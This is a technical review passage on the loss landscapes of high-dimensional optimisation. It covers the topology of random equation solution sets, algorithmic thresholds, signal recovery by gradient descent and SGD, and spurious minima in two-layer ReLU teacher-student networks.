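The sphere has $N-1$ dimensions, and each of the $M$ equations removes one, so the solutions form a set of dimension $N-M-1$. This set could cross itself or have a corner only where the gradients of the $M$ functions along the sphere are linearly dependent. Linear dependence requires $N-M$ further conditions to hold, one more than the dimension of the solution set, so it almost never happens with random functions. The solutions therefore form a manifold, a set that looks like flat space near each of its points.

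With $N=3$ and $M=1$, the manifold is a curve. For example, the equation $x_3^2=2$ on a sphere of radius $\sqrt3$ has two circles of solutions, one in each hemisphere, with no path of solutions between them. As the target rises from 2 to 3, the circles shrink to the poles, and above 3 there are no solutions.

The cost is zero on the manifold. The manifold is the canyon floor from the first section, except that Kent-Dobias pictures a network of canyons. At a solution, the Hessian of the cost is $\sum_k\nabla V_k\nabla V_k^{\mathsf T}$. With 1,000 unknowns and 250 equations, the cost rises in 250 directions and is flat in the other 749.

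### Counting holes and pieces

To find out whether the canyons connect, Kent-Dobias calculated the average Euler characteristic of the solution manifold. For a surface divided into polygons, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube gives $8-12+6=2$, as does any other division of a sphere-like surface. The surface of a doughnut gives 0, and each additional handle subtracts 2. Two separate spheres give 4. A large positive value therefore suggests many separate pieces, and a large negative value suggests many holes.

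One can get the same number from a landscape by treating one direction as height, finding the points where the surface is level, and adding $+1$ for each bottom or top and $-1$ for each saddle. A sphere has one bottom and one top, so the total is 2. A doughnut standing on its edge also has two saddles, at the bottom and top of its hole, so the total is 0. In more dimensions, a level point counts $+1$ if the number of downward directions is even and $-1$ if it is odd.

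The Kac-Rice formula, used earlier to count critical points, gives this sum without the absolute value around its determinant, because each point then counts with the sign of the determinant.

In the result, the height $m$ is the overlap with a randomly chosen point on the sphere. Contributions come from the equator, $m=0$, and in some cases from two heights $\pm m_*$ with

$$m_*^2=1-\frac{\alpha}{f'(1)}\big(V_0^2+f(1)\big).$$

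The highest solution is the one nearest to the chosen point. For quadratic functions with $\alpha=\frac14$ and $V_0=1$, its overlap with that point is 0.79.

Kent-Dobias distinguishes five phases. The last column of the table gives their ranges for quadratic functions with one equation for every four unknowns.

| Phase | Average Euler characteristic | Simplest interpretation | Range of V₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
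| I | 2 | One piece, shaped like a sphere | Does not occur |
| II | Large and negative | Many holes, but simple near the top and bottom | Below 1.798 |
| III | Large and negative | Holes all the way to the top and bottom | 1.798 to 1.866 |
| IV | Large and positive | More separate pieces than holes | 1.866 to 1.867 |
| V | Exponentially small | Usually no solutions | Above 1.867 |

These interpretations apply when the manifold has an even number of dimensions, because the Euler characteristic of an odd-dimensional manifold is always zero. Kent-Dobias expects odd-dimensional manifolds to have similar shapes to even-dimensional ones. Linear equations produce only phases I and V, because a plane either intersects a sphere in a smaller sphere or misses it.

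The first two boundaries, which he calls onset and shattering, have explicit formulas:

$$V_{\mathrm{on}}^2=\frac{f(1)}{\alpha}\big(1-\alpha+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\big),\qquad
V_{\mathrm{sh}}^2=\frac{f(1)}{\alpha}\Big(1-\frac{f(1)}{f'(1)}\Big)\big(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\big)^2 .$$

With $f(1)=\frac12$, $f'(1)=1$ and $\alpha=\frac14$, they give $V_{\mathrm{on}}^2=3.232$ and $V_{\mathrm{sh}}^2=3.482$. The satisfiability threshold, which has to be found numerically, is 1.8672. Urbani earlier estimated it as 1.871 and, according to Kent-Dobias, attributes the difference to numerical inaccuracy in the replica calculation.

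A path can go round a hole, so in phases II and III the solutions may still form one connected canyon, although the paths through it become more complicated. The onset matters most for a search that starts at a random point, because the solutions nearest that point lie in a part of the manifold that is simple below the onset and has holes above it. In phase IV, a walk restricted to solutions usually cannot leave the piece where it starts, unless a large connected piece survives among the small ones. For these quadratic functions, phase IV covers less than 0.1% of the range of targets that have solutions.

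The Euler characteristic does not change at $V_0=1$, where Urbani found that replica symmetry breaks. Kent-Dobias conjectures that this transition is a property of the cost function, not the solution set. He points to the case $M=1$, where the solutions are the configurations of a spherical spin glass at one energy. For quadratic functions, the corresponding transition would occur at an energy where the set of configurations is not known to change.

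### Where gradient descent stops

Kamali and Urbani studied gradient descent for the same quadratic functions at $\alpha=\frac14$. They derived equations for an infinite system, solved them numerically, and compared the results with simulations with 500 unknowns and 125 equations. The cost fell exponentially towards zero for $V_0$ up to about 1.7, well past the point where replica symmetry breaks.

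To estimate where descent stops finding solutions, Kamali and Urbani measured the time needed to reduce the cost per unknown to $10^{-6}$. This time grew quickly with $V_0$, and a power law fitted to it diverged at $V_0$ of about 1.86. The satisfiability threshold is close to this value, so descent may succeed wherever solutions exist, but they left this open.

Kent-Dobias's later calculation puts the shattering value only 0.0012 below the satisfiability threshold, and the fitted end point of descent is far too rough to distinguish between them. Shattering is a plausible end point because Kent-Dobias conjectured that descent stops there in spherical spin glasses. A test would be easier with higher-degree functions, for which the two values can be further apart.

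When $V_0$ was well below the threshold, the final $x$ kept a positive overlap with the random starting point. This agrees with the calculation of $m_*$, which shows that solutions exist fairly close to any typical starting point.

In his 2024 thesis, Urbani warns against concentrating on plain gradient descent, because practitioners rarely use it. Knowing exactly where it stops would not show what better algorithms can do.

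### An algorithm with a guarantee

Montanari and Subag designed an algorithm that provably finds near-solutions, where the average squared error per equation is below any chosen positive number. For quadratic functions, it works as follows.

1. Start at the centre of the sphere and take a small step in a random direction.
2. Among the directions at right angles to the current $x$, find one in which the cost curves downwards as steeply as possible.
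3. Take a small step along this line, in whichever of its two directions the slope does not rise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $x$ reaches the surface of the sphere.

Each step is at right angles to $x$, so it increases the squared length by a fixed amount. The number of steps depends on the desired accuracy but not on $N$. If the functions have linear terms, the algorithm first runs a phase that uses only slopes.

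The algorithm works because the Hessian has the same two parts as the hinge loss Hessian in the section on jamming. The first part leaves at least $N-M$ directions flat. The second part, a random symmetric matrix multiplied by the square root of the cost, creates downward curvature whenever there are fewer equations than unknowns and the cost is positive. This curvature weakens as the cost falls, so the algorithm succeeds only if the cost reaches zero before $x$ reaches the surface.

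This argument could fail because the position depends on the same random functions as the Hessian. But Montanari and Subag showed that, at any point chosen in advance, the probability of too little downward curvature is of order $e^{-cN^2}$ for some constant $c$, which is small enough to rule out exceptions everywhere inside the sphere at once.

A simple bound from their analysis guarantees success for quadratic functions when $\alpha<1/(1+V_0^2)$, which at $\alpha=\frac14$ means $V_0<1.732$. Solving their full equation for the cost extends the guarantee to $V_0$ of about 1.8670. They also proved that even near-solutions do not exist when $V_0^2>f'(1)/\alpha-f(1)$, which in this case means $V_0>1.8708$.

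The algorithm therefore works beyond the shattering value of 1.8660, up to within 0.0002 of Kent-Dobias's satisfiability threshold. It can do this even though the solution set is in separate pieces, because it approaches from inside the sphere and needs to reach only one of them. The remaining 0.0002 may not be a real gap. Kent-Dobias's threshold comes from an average over all random systems, which may not be exact for a typical one. Urbani's replica calculation also finds a continuous range of overlaps around the threshold, and in spin glasses with such a range, algorithms of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the lowest energy.

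### When solutions exist but algorithms miss them

Functions of higher degree can have a clear gap between the highest load at which the algorithm works and the highest load at which solutions exist. For $f(q)=0.33^2q^{10}$ and $V_0=1$, Montanari and Subag find that their algorithm works up to a load of about 0.35, while the replica method predicts solutions up to 0.41. Kent-Dobias's formula gives a shattering load of about 0.325, so the algorithm again works beyond shattering. For very high degrees $p$, with $f(q)=q^p$ and $V_0^2=\gamma\ln p$ for a constant $\gamma>1$, solutions exist up to a load of about $1/\gamma$, but the algorithm reaches only about $4/(\gamma\ln p)$.

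Montanari and Subag (2026) proved in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations* that no Lipschitz algorithm does better. An algorithm is Lipschitz if, with suitable scaling, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the coefficients. Above the algorithmic threshold, the squared error of any such algorithm stays above a fixed fraction of the squared error of a random guess.

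The proof extends the overlap-gap argument from pairs of problems to a tree of equation systems. Systems on nearby branches share most of their randomness, and those on distant branches share little. The amount of randomness two systems share almost completely determines the overlap between a Lipschitz algorithm's outputs on them, so the outputs must also form a tree. Montanari and Subag bounded the average cost of such a tree from below, and the best possible bound equals the cost their algorithm achieves. It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm that is not Lipschitz can do better, but they expect that none can.

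Montanari and Subag tested whether the functions need to be Gaussian by running stochastic gradient descent on averages of many nonlinear terms, each depending on a different random projection of $x$. The final loss was close to the prediction for the best Lipschitz algorithm. This is encouraging, but the averages had up to thousands of terms, which makes them nearly Gaussian, so the test provides little evidence about functions as structured as a neural network's loss.

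The same experiments show that a common explanation for successful training covers less than half of the loads at which these equations can be solved. In this explanation, the functions are almost linear around the starting point, so descent goes to the nearest solution and small changes to the training procedure hardly matter. With cubic functions, two runs that started at the same point but used the data in different orders ended at almost the same solution up to a load of about 0.3. At higher loads the solutions moved apart, although training could succeed up to about 0.845. Montanari and Subag calculated a sharp change at 0.35 for a randomised version of their own algorithm.

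### How wide a solution region is

A canyon defined by equations has length but no width, because a step in any of $M$ directions leaves it. Solution sets defined by inequalities have width, which Kent-Dobias measures with the two kinds of spheres mentioned in the section on continuous weights. Wedged spheres have a fixed radius and touch just enough boundaries to hold them in place, which is $D$ in $D$ dimensions. The radius of an inscribed sphere can vary, so it takes $D+1$ contacts to fix both its position and its radius.

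In a triangle, a circle of radius zero fits into each of the three corners. As the radius grows, the centres of these wedged circles move inwards and meet at the centre of the inscribed circle. Their paths form a graph with three ends and one junction. In $D$ dimensions, $D+1$ paths meet at every junction. A connected graph with $J$ junctions and no loops therefore has $(D-1)J+2$ ends, and each loop reduces this number by 2. If the inscribed spheres (the junctions) vastly outnumber the wedged points (the ends), the graph must contain many loops.

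For the perceptron, a sphere of radius $r$ fits around a solution if the solution satisfies every constraint with margin $\kappa+r$, so the largest sphere surrounds the solution with the largest margin. At a load of 1, Gardner's formula gives a largest margin of about 0.47. If the task requires only $\kappa=-0.5$, the largest sphere has a radius of about 0.97, while the weight vector has length $\sqrt N$. With a million weights, a change of about 0.1% of the vector's length is then enough to violate a constraint, if it points in the worst direction. A random change of the same size would alter each weighted sum by only about 0.001. Because the radius depends on the worst direction, a region with a small radius can still contain a great many solutions, which local entropy counts.

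## Recovering a hidden signal by gradient descent

The labels in the previous section's random equations follow no rule, so solutions to those equations cannot predict new labels. In this section, a hidden vector called the signal generates the data, and we ask whether gradient descent finds it. We measure success by the magnetisation $m$, the overlap between the weights and the signal, which is close to 0 for random weights and equals 1 at the signal.

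### A signal in a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor

The spiked matrix-tensor model hides a signal $x^*$ of $N$ real numbers, with $\sum_i(x_i^*)^2=N$, in two noisy tables:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{x_i^*x_j^*}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\Delta_2}\,\xi_{ij},\qquad T_{ijk}=\frac{\sqrt2\,x_i^*x_j^*x_k^*}{N}+\sqrt{\Delta_3}\,\xi_{ijk}.$$

The $\xi$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ set the noise levels. The loss of a candidate $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that it would produce these data. Apart from constants,

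$$L(x)=E(x)-N\Big(\frac{m^2}{2\Delta_2}+\frac{m^3}{3\Delta_3}\Big).$$

The noise term $E(x)$ is the energy of a mixed spherical spin glass with pairwise and three-way interactions. The other terms pull $x$ towards the signal. This loss has no separate constraints, so a trap here is a local minimum with $m$ near zero.

*Passed & Spurious* (2019) first showed that gradient descent can recover the signal even when exponentially many traps exist. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues explained how in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019). When $\Delta_3=1$ and the signal strength of the matrix, $s=1/\Delta_2$, is 1.9, traps exist and descent fails. At $s=2.3$ traps still exist but descent succeeds, and at $s=2.7$ the traps are gone.

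### How descent escapes

At $m=0$, the landscape has a threshold energy, like that of the spherical spin glass, at which the traps are most numerous and only just stable. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assumed that these traps attract almost every random start, then confirmed this by solving the dynamics.

Apart from an overall scale, the Hessian at a critical point with $m=0$ is

$$W+c\,I-\theta\,ee^{\mathsf T},\qquad \theta=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+2/\Delta_3}}.$$

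As in the spin glass, $W$ is a Gaussian random matrix, and the shift $c$ is larger for deeper traps. Here $W$ is scaled so that its semicircle of eigenvalues lies between −2 and 2. The last term comes from the signal and adds downward curvature only along the signal's direction $e$.

If $\theta$ is below 1, the random matrix drowns out this term. The lowest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the semicircle, $c-2$, and its eigenvector has practically no overlap with the signal. Once $\theta$ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue leaves the semicircle and sits at

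$$c-\theta-\frac1\theta .$$

Its eigenvector has a squared overlap of $1-1/\theta^2$ with the signal. This change is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who described it in 2005 for a related kind of random matrix.

At the threshold energy, $c=2$ and the separated eigenvalue equals $-(\theta-1)^2/\theta$, which is negative as soon as it appears. The threshold traps then become saddle points with one downhill direction, which leads towards the signal. A deeper trap with $c=2.5$ stays stable until $\theta$ reaches 2. At $s=2.3$ and $\Delta_3=1$, $\theta$ is only 1.11, so every trap with $c$ above about 2.011 is still stable. These traps do not prevent recovery because descent from a random start does not reach them. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) describes the resulting trajectories, in which the energy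 approaches its threshold value and then suddenly falls further.

Setting $\theta=1$ gives the point where descent begins to work, $s^2=s+2/\Delta_3$, or $s=2$ for $\Delta_3=1$. The formula agrees with earlier numerical estimates of the thresholds, but it remains a conjecture. The argument also depends on high dimension, because in a low-dimensional landscape descent from a random start has a real chance of ending in any of the traps.

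### Why message passing does better

Approximate message passing, an iterative method related to the cavity method, already works above $s=1$. Urbani explains that its progress exactly follows a replica-symmetric free energy, a function of $m$ alone. The algorithm fails only where a minimum of this function keeps it at low magnetisation, and traps in the full landscape do not stop it. However, it is guaranteed to converge only if the data have exactly the statistics it assumes, whereas gradient descent can run on almost any loss.

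The formula for $\theta$ also shows that including the tensor can make descent fail. If the tensor is pure noise ($\Delta_3\to\infty$), its term drops out of the loss and descent works above $s=1$, just as message passing does. So with $\Delta_3=1$ and $s$ between 1 and 2, descent would find a vector correlated with the signal if it used only the matrix, but it fails when it uses the tensor as well. Near $m=0$, the tensor's pull toward the signal is proportional to $m^2$ and hardly matters, while its noise makes the whole landscape rougher. Adding thermal noise to gradient descent does not remove the problem. According to Urbani, the resulting Langevin dynamics also needs a stronger signal than message passing when $\Delta_3<1$.

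### Doubts about the mechanism

Urbani calls the matrix-tensor model a "pathological" exception. The explanation assumes that all the traps that attract descent become unstable at the same signal strength, and that only the signal can attract the dynamics once they do. He expects both assumptions to fail in most problems. He also doubts that a general theory is possible, because the final state of gradient descent on a rough landscape can depend on arbitrary details of its first steps, as in the mixed models discussed in the section on spherical spin glasses.

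His example of a more realistic case is phase retrieval, in which one has to recover a signal $w^*$ from $M=\alpha N$ measurements

$$y_\mu=\frac{|\xi^\mu\cdot w^*|}{\sqrt N}$$

with known Gaussian vectors $\xi^\mu$. The measurements do not reveal the overall sign, so $-w^*$ is an equally good answer. Unlike with random labels, a higher load makes the problem easier. Message passing recovers the signal above $\alpha=1.13$.

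Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, followed the Hessian along the path of descent. Their loss was the squared error of $y_\mu^2$, divided by $1+y_\mu^2$ to limit the influence of rare large measurements. The Hessian at a random starting point has a downhill direction correlated with the signal once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.13. At the traps where descent ends, such a direction appears only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 6.55.

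Between these loads, descent starts with a useful direction and loses it on the way down. At $\alpha\approx5.05$, for example, the separated eigenvalue goes back into the bulk of the spectrum at time 3. An infinite system cannot use the direction before then. Its magnetisation starts at about $1/\sqrt N$ and grows as

$$m(t)\approx\frac{e^{kt}}{\sqrt N}$$

for some constant $k$, so it needs a time proportional to $\ln N$ to become appreciable.

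In a finite system, $\ln N$ is not a long time. Bonnaire and colleagues ran descent with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 unknowns, and it often recovered the signal at $\alpha$ far below 6.55. One successful run at $\alpha=3.1$ reached a plateau where the magnetisation had an absolute value of about 0.4 and a downhill direction still existed, then went on to recover the signal. Going from 512 to 2,048 unknowns raises $\ln N$ by only 22%, so simulations are a poor guide to the infinite limit.

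To remove this effect, they first ran descent for 60,000 steps with the magnetisation held at zero and then released it. Descent now began to succeed at about $\alpha=5.5$ for all three sizes. This supports the idea that traps near $m=0$ are the obstacle, although the remaining gap to 6.55 is unexplained. When they instead started descent along the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, full recovery began at about $\alpha=2.14$. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) found in *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape* that with extra hidden units in the student, the initial transition generally needs less data.

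### Does the noise in SGD help?

The matrix-tensor loss is not a sum over examples, so one cannot run stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on it in the usual way. The phase retrieval loss is such a sum, and in simulations in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová, 2021), SGD recovered the signal at loads where plain gradient descent did not. Plain gradient descent could also get trapped when it started very close to the signal, yet succeed when it started with less information about it.

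These simulations have the finite-size problem just described, and the theory for an infinite system was too slow to solve over long times. Kamali and Urbani therefore turned to a simpler problem. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, kept the random quadratic functions of the previous section but let a signal $w^*$ generate the labels:

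$$y_\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i<j}J^\mu_{ij}\,w_i^*w_j^*,\qquad L(w)=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{\alpha N}\Big(y_\mu-\frac1N\sum_{i<j}J^\mu_{ij}\,w_iw_j\Big)^2 .$$

The algorithm takes the labels and the matrices $J^\mu$ as input. Fyodorov showed that the signal and its negative are the only weights with zero loss above $\alpha=1$.

At each step, the algorithm includes each example with probability $b$ and updates the weights by

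$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_\mu\sigma_\mu(t)\,\nabla\ell_\mu(w(t)),$$

where $\ell_\mu$ is the loss on example $\mu$, and $\sigma_\mu(t)$ is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. With $b=1$ this is gradient descent. Dividing by $b$ keeps the average step the same for every batch size.

Kamali and Urbani solved this algorithm with dynamical mean-field theory. The theory replaces the $N$ interacting weights by a few averages that stop fluctuating when $N$ is infinite:

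- the magnetisation $m(t)$;
- the correlation $C(t,t')$, the overlap between the weights at two times;
- the response $R(t,t')$, which measures how much a small push at time $t'$ changes the weights at time $t$.

The correlation and response are needed because the same data act on the weights at every step, so the next step depends on the whole history. But it depends only on the past, so a computer can advance the equations one step at a time. The equations give the mean squared distance to the signal as $1-2m(t)+C(t,t)$. In phase retrieval, each round of the calculation also requires simulating a complicated random process until it is self-consistent. Random quadratic measurements avoid this simulation and require sampling only the choice of batches. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) derives such equations for a continuous-time version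 of SGD by treating the hidden signal as extra weights that never change. The derivation covers labels that depend on projections of the input, as in phase retrieval.

The calculation used a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ and starting weights with the same length as the signal. It also used a warm start, with a magnetisation of $10^{-4}$, because an infinite system that starts at exactly zero stays there. Kamali and Urbani measured how long the squared distance took to fall below 0.15 and fitted this time with a power law, $\tau_0|\alpha-\alpha^*|^{-z}$. They estimated the recovery threshold as the fitted $\alpha^*$, the load at which this time becomes infinite.

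| Share of the data used per step | Variance of the factor $\sigma_\mu/b$ | Fitted recovery threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (gradient descent) | 0 | 2.28 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.84 |

SGD needs about a fifth fewer measurements than gradient descent to recover the signal when each step uses 10% of the data. It also takes fewer steps at a given load.

The exact thresholds are less certain than the ranking of the algorithms. The SGD times span only a factor of ten, which is a narrow range for a power-law fit, and the difference between 2.28 and 2.26 is too small to mean much. Oddly, a noise variance of 4 barely changes the threshold, while a variance of 9 changes it a lot. At 2.28, where the estimated time for gradient descent diverges, SGD with 10% batches still reaches the signal in a finite time. This comparison is better evidence because it needs no fit for SGD.

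The warm start is another limitation. A magnetisation of $10^{-4}$ is typical of a random start with $10^8$ unknowns, far more than anyone could simulate here. But Bonnaire and colleagues showed that such effects disappear slowly, so the thresholds for an infinite system with a truly random start could be higher.

Near its threshold, each algorithm first settles in a state with little or no correlation with the signal and leaves it much later. Gradient descent ages in this state, as a glass does. SGD instead reaches a steady state, in which noise keeps the weights moving but their statistics no longer depend on the waiting time. The instability of fixed traps therefore cannot directly explain how SGD escapes, and Kamali and Urbani leave the question open.

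The benefit of SGD over gradient descent depends on how SGD uses the data. As the learning rate goes to zero, ordinary SGD becomes gradient descent, so the difference disappears. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that one-pass SGD, which uses each example only once, needs more examples than gradient descent to learn a single hidden direction.

In phase retrieval and the quadratic problem with $\alpha>1$, the loss is positive wherever gradient descent ends without recovering the signal. The matrix-tensor loss has no meaningful zero because of the noise, but its traps still have higher loss than the minimum near the signal. In all three problems, gradient descent therefore fails by getting stuck at a higher loss, rather than by finding a wrong solution that fits the data equally well.

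### Fewer measurements than unknowns

Below $\alpha=1$, zero loss no longer identifies the signal. For quadratic measurements, the signal is one point in a solution set with about $(1-\alpha)N$ dimensions, like the canyons of the previous section. Consider the solutions with the same length as the signal. The Kac-Rice formula gives their average volume at magnetisation $m$, up to factors that do not affect the exponential rate, as

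$$(1-m^2)^{(1-\alpha)N/2}.$$

This is largest at $m=0$. With 10,000 unknowns and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the volume at $m=0.1$ is already smaller by a factor of about $10^{11}$. Nearly all of these solutions therefore have almost no overlap with the signal. Their mean squared error on a new measurement is $1-m^2$, or about 1, compared with ½ for always predicting zero. These solutions are spurious, and selecting a better one requires a rule other than the loss.

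Linear measurements, $y_\mu=\xi^\mu\cdot w^*/\sqrt N$, show how gradient descent selects. Every gradient is a combination of the input vectors, so descent changes only the part of $w$ that lies in their span. The rest keeps its starting value. Descent therefore ends at the solution closest to where it started, and SGD ends at the same point. With random inputs, the mean squared error on new measurements is

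$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|w(0)-w^*|^2}{N}.$$

At $\alpha=0.3$, gradient descent starting from zero gives an error of 0.7. Starting from a random vector with the same length as the signal gives 1.4, which is worse than the error of 1 from simply estimating the signal as zero. Both runs reach zero training loss.

Gradient descent started at zero converges to the solution with the smallest norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and warns that a preference for small norm does not guarantee good predictions. For example, label noise of variance $v$ adds $v\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the test error, and this term diverges as $\alpha$ approaches 1. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) finds the same kind of divergence for a stochastic gradient flow without regularisation.

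In nonlinear problems, the size of the starting weights can matter even more. If they are very small in the quadratic problem, the first steps of descent repeatedly apply the matrix

$$\frac1N\sum_\mu y_\mu J^\mu$$

to $w$. This matrix is the sum of noise and a term that points along the signal, so the BBP criterion applies again. It gives a leading eigenvector correlated with the signal above $\alpha=\tfrac12$, with an overlap of about 0.61 at $\alpha=0.8$. A small start should thus grow in a useful direction even though the loss has spurious solutions. This calculation covers only the beginning of training and does not determine which solution descent reaches.

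Starting gradient descent from small values works well for sparse signals, in which most components are zero. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) writes each component of the estimate as $u_i^2-v_i^2$ and trains $u$ and $v$. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so small components grow exponentially, at rates set by the data. Components that the data strongly support become large while the others are still tiny. Descent then converges to the true signal, provided it is sparse, even though denser vectors may fit the data as well or better.

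The learning rate can affect which solution gradient descent reaches. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies a model with a single training example, which the weights fit if $\sum_i x_iw_i^2=y$. For $x=(2,1)$ and $y=2$, the solution with the smallest norm is $w=(1,0)$, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 16. The flattest solution is $w=(0,\sqrt2)$, where that eigenvalue is 8. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.2$ the limit is 10, which rules out the solution with the smallest norm. In the paper's calculations, neither minimising the norm nor maximising flatness is enough on its own to give the best predictions.

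Which solution SGD reaches does not always affect how well the network predicts. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), SGD with small steps ends at the minimum closest to its start. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) also finds that the starting weights determine which of many zero-loss networks SGD reaches. In both cases, every zero-loss network gives the correct answer on every possible input.

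Urbani proposed adding a hidden layer to the quadratic problem to study training with more weights than examples. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, then applied dynamical mean-field theory to a network with $K$ hidden neurons. The labels were a nonlinear function of one hidden direction, plus noise, and their main example had 0.3 training examples per weight.

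Starting from small output weights, gradient descent first learned the hidden direction, and the training and test errors fell together. A slow stage followed, in which the test error stayed roughly constant. After a time proportional to $K$, the network began to fit the noise, with wider networks taking longer. The training error went to zero, but the test error rose to that of a method whose features do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". The network predicted best before it reached a solution, while the training loss was still positive.

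Their equations are exact for a simplified model that replaces the network's errors on the examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same covariance. They report that the equations also describe real two-layer networks well. With large initial output weights, training can reach zero loss without learning the hidden direction well.

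## Two-layer networks learning from a teacher network

In most of the previous section, a single hidden vector generated the labels. Now let the teacher be a network with $M$ hidden units, whose weight vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$ never change, and let the student have $K$ units of the same kind. If the units are ReLUs, the student computes

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\Big),$$

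where the input $x$ has $N$ independent standard Gaussian components. Here, over-parameterised means that the student has more hidden units than the teacher, $K>M$. Any student with $K\ge M$ can copy the teacher exactly, because spare units can have zero weights.

Elsewhere, "over-parametrized" usually means having more weights than examples. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018) gives a condition closer to that meaning. With $P$ examples, local search can reach a global minimum of the loss if the network has at least $\sqrt{2P}$ hidden units, which is 142 units for 10,000 examples. This condition does not depend on the size of a teacher. For the ReLU networks below, the loss is half the mean squared error over all possible inputs, as if the training data were unlimited. No student then has more weights than examples, so the theorems from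 the section on jamming that need one hidden neuron per example do not apply.

Unlimited data also remove the quenched disorder, which causes the traps in a glass, so the traps in this loss must have another cause. The training loss now equals the test error, so there can be no spurious solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data.

### Traps at equal width

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that this loss can have local minima that are not global even when student and teacher have equally many units. Several researchers had hoped to prove that it has none in this case. Safran and Shamir used teachers with orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each size up to 20 units and found no such minima with fewer than six units. With six units, 0.3% of the runs ended in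 one. The share rose to 35% with ten units and 94% with 20.

Gradient descent never reaches a point where the slope is exactly zero, so stopping does not prove that it has found a local minimum. Safran and Shamir therefore used exact arithmetic to bound the slope at the stopping point, the smallest curvature, and how fast the curvature changes nearby. Together these bounds guarantee a local minimum within a tiny distance of that point. The proof covers teachers with 6 to 20 units and extends to nearly all random teachers of these sizes if the input has enough dimensions, because random vectors are then nearly perpendicular to each other.

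In the six-unit trap, five student units each have a component of 0.99 along their own teacher vector (all components are in units of the teacher vectors' length). The sixth points against the remaining teacher vector, with a component of −0.60. The other five each have a component of 0.31 along that vector, so the six components add up to 0.94, close to the correct total of 1. The student predicts fairly well, with a loss of 0.025, about 2.5% of what the best constant output would give. No small change to its weights reduces this loss.

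To see why this arrangement is stable, write the ReLU as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12 z .$$

The $|z|$ part is the same for a weight vector and its opposite, so a unit that points the wrong way still gets this part right. Only the linear part is wrong, and the other units can correct it, because it depends only on the sum of all the weight vectors. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, show that the loss splits accordingly into the error of the $|z|$ parts plus

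$$\frac{1}{8N}\Big|\sum_k w_k-\sum_m v_m\Big|^2 .$$

In the six-unit trap, this linear term contributes only about 2% of the loss. The rest comes from the $|z|$ parts, which fit worse because the five units have tilted. To turn around, the sixth unit would have to pass through directions where its $|z|$ part fits even worse.

### Families of traps and their loss levels

Jie Huang, Bruno Loureiro and Stefano Sarao Mannelli extended this picture to larger networks in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They first reduced the weights to overlaps,

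$$Q_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{N},\qquad R_{im}=\frac{w_i\cdot v_m}{N}.$$

The weighted sums that enter the units are jointly Gaussian, and these overlaps are their covariances. Consider two units whose weighted sums have variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The average product of their outputs is

$$I(a,b,c)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\left[\sqrt{ab-c^2}+c\,\arccos\Big(\frac{-c}{\sqrt{ab}}\Big)\right].$$

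Expanding the squared error turns the loss into a sum of such terms, one for each pair of units. With 17 units in each network, 442 overlaps determine the loss, regardless of the input dimension.

Gradient descent also reduces to equations for the overlaps alone. Unlike the dynamical mean-field theory of the previous section, these equations involve only the current overlaps, not their history, because training does not reuse a fixed set of examples. Stochastic gradient descent follows the same equations if it takes small steps and uses each example once. A trap is a stable fixed point of these equations.

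In simulations, $k_1$ of the student units at a trap pointed against their teacher vectors and the others pointed along theirs. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli therefore assumed that all units within each of these two groups have the same overlaps. For equal widths this leaves 11 unknowns, and solving for them at each $k_1$ gives a family of traps with its own loss. As $k_1$ grows, the other units have to compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

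The final losses of 10,000 simulated runs clustered at these predicted levels. Because the two-group assumption came from the simulations, the solver could miss traps with less symmetry, but the match suggests that it finds the ones that training usually reaches. The same levels appeared when the teacher vectors were random vectors in 196 to 784 dimensions, which are only roughly at right angles, though the losses spread more widely around each level.

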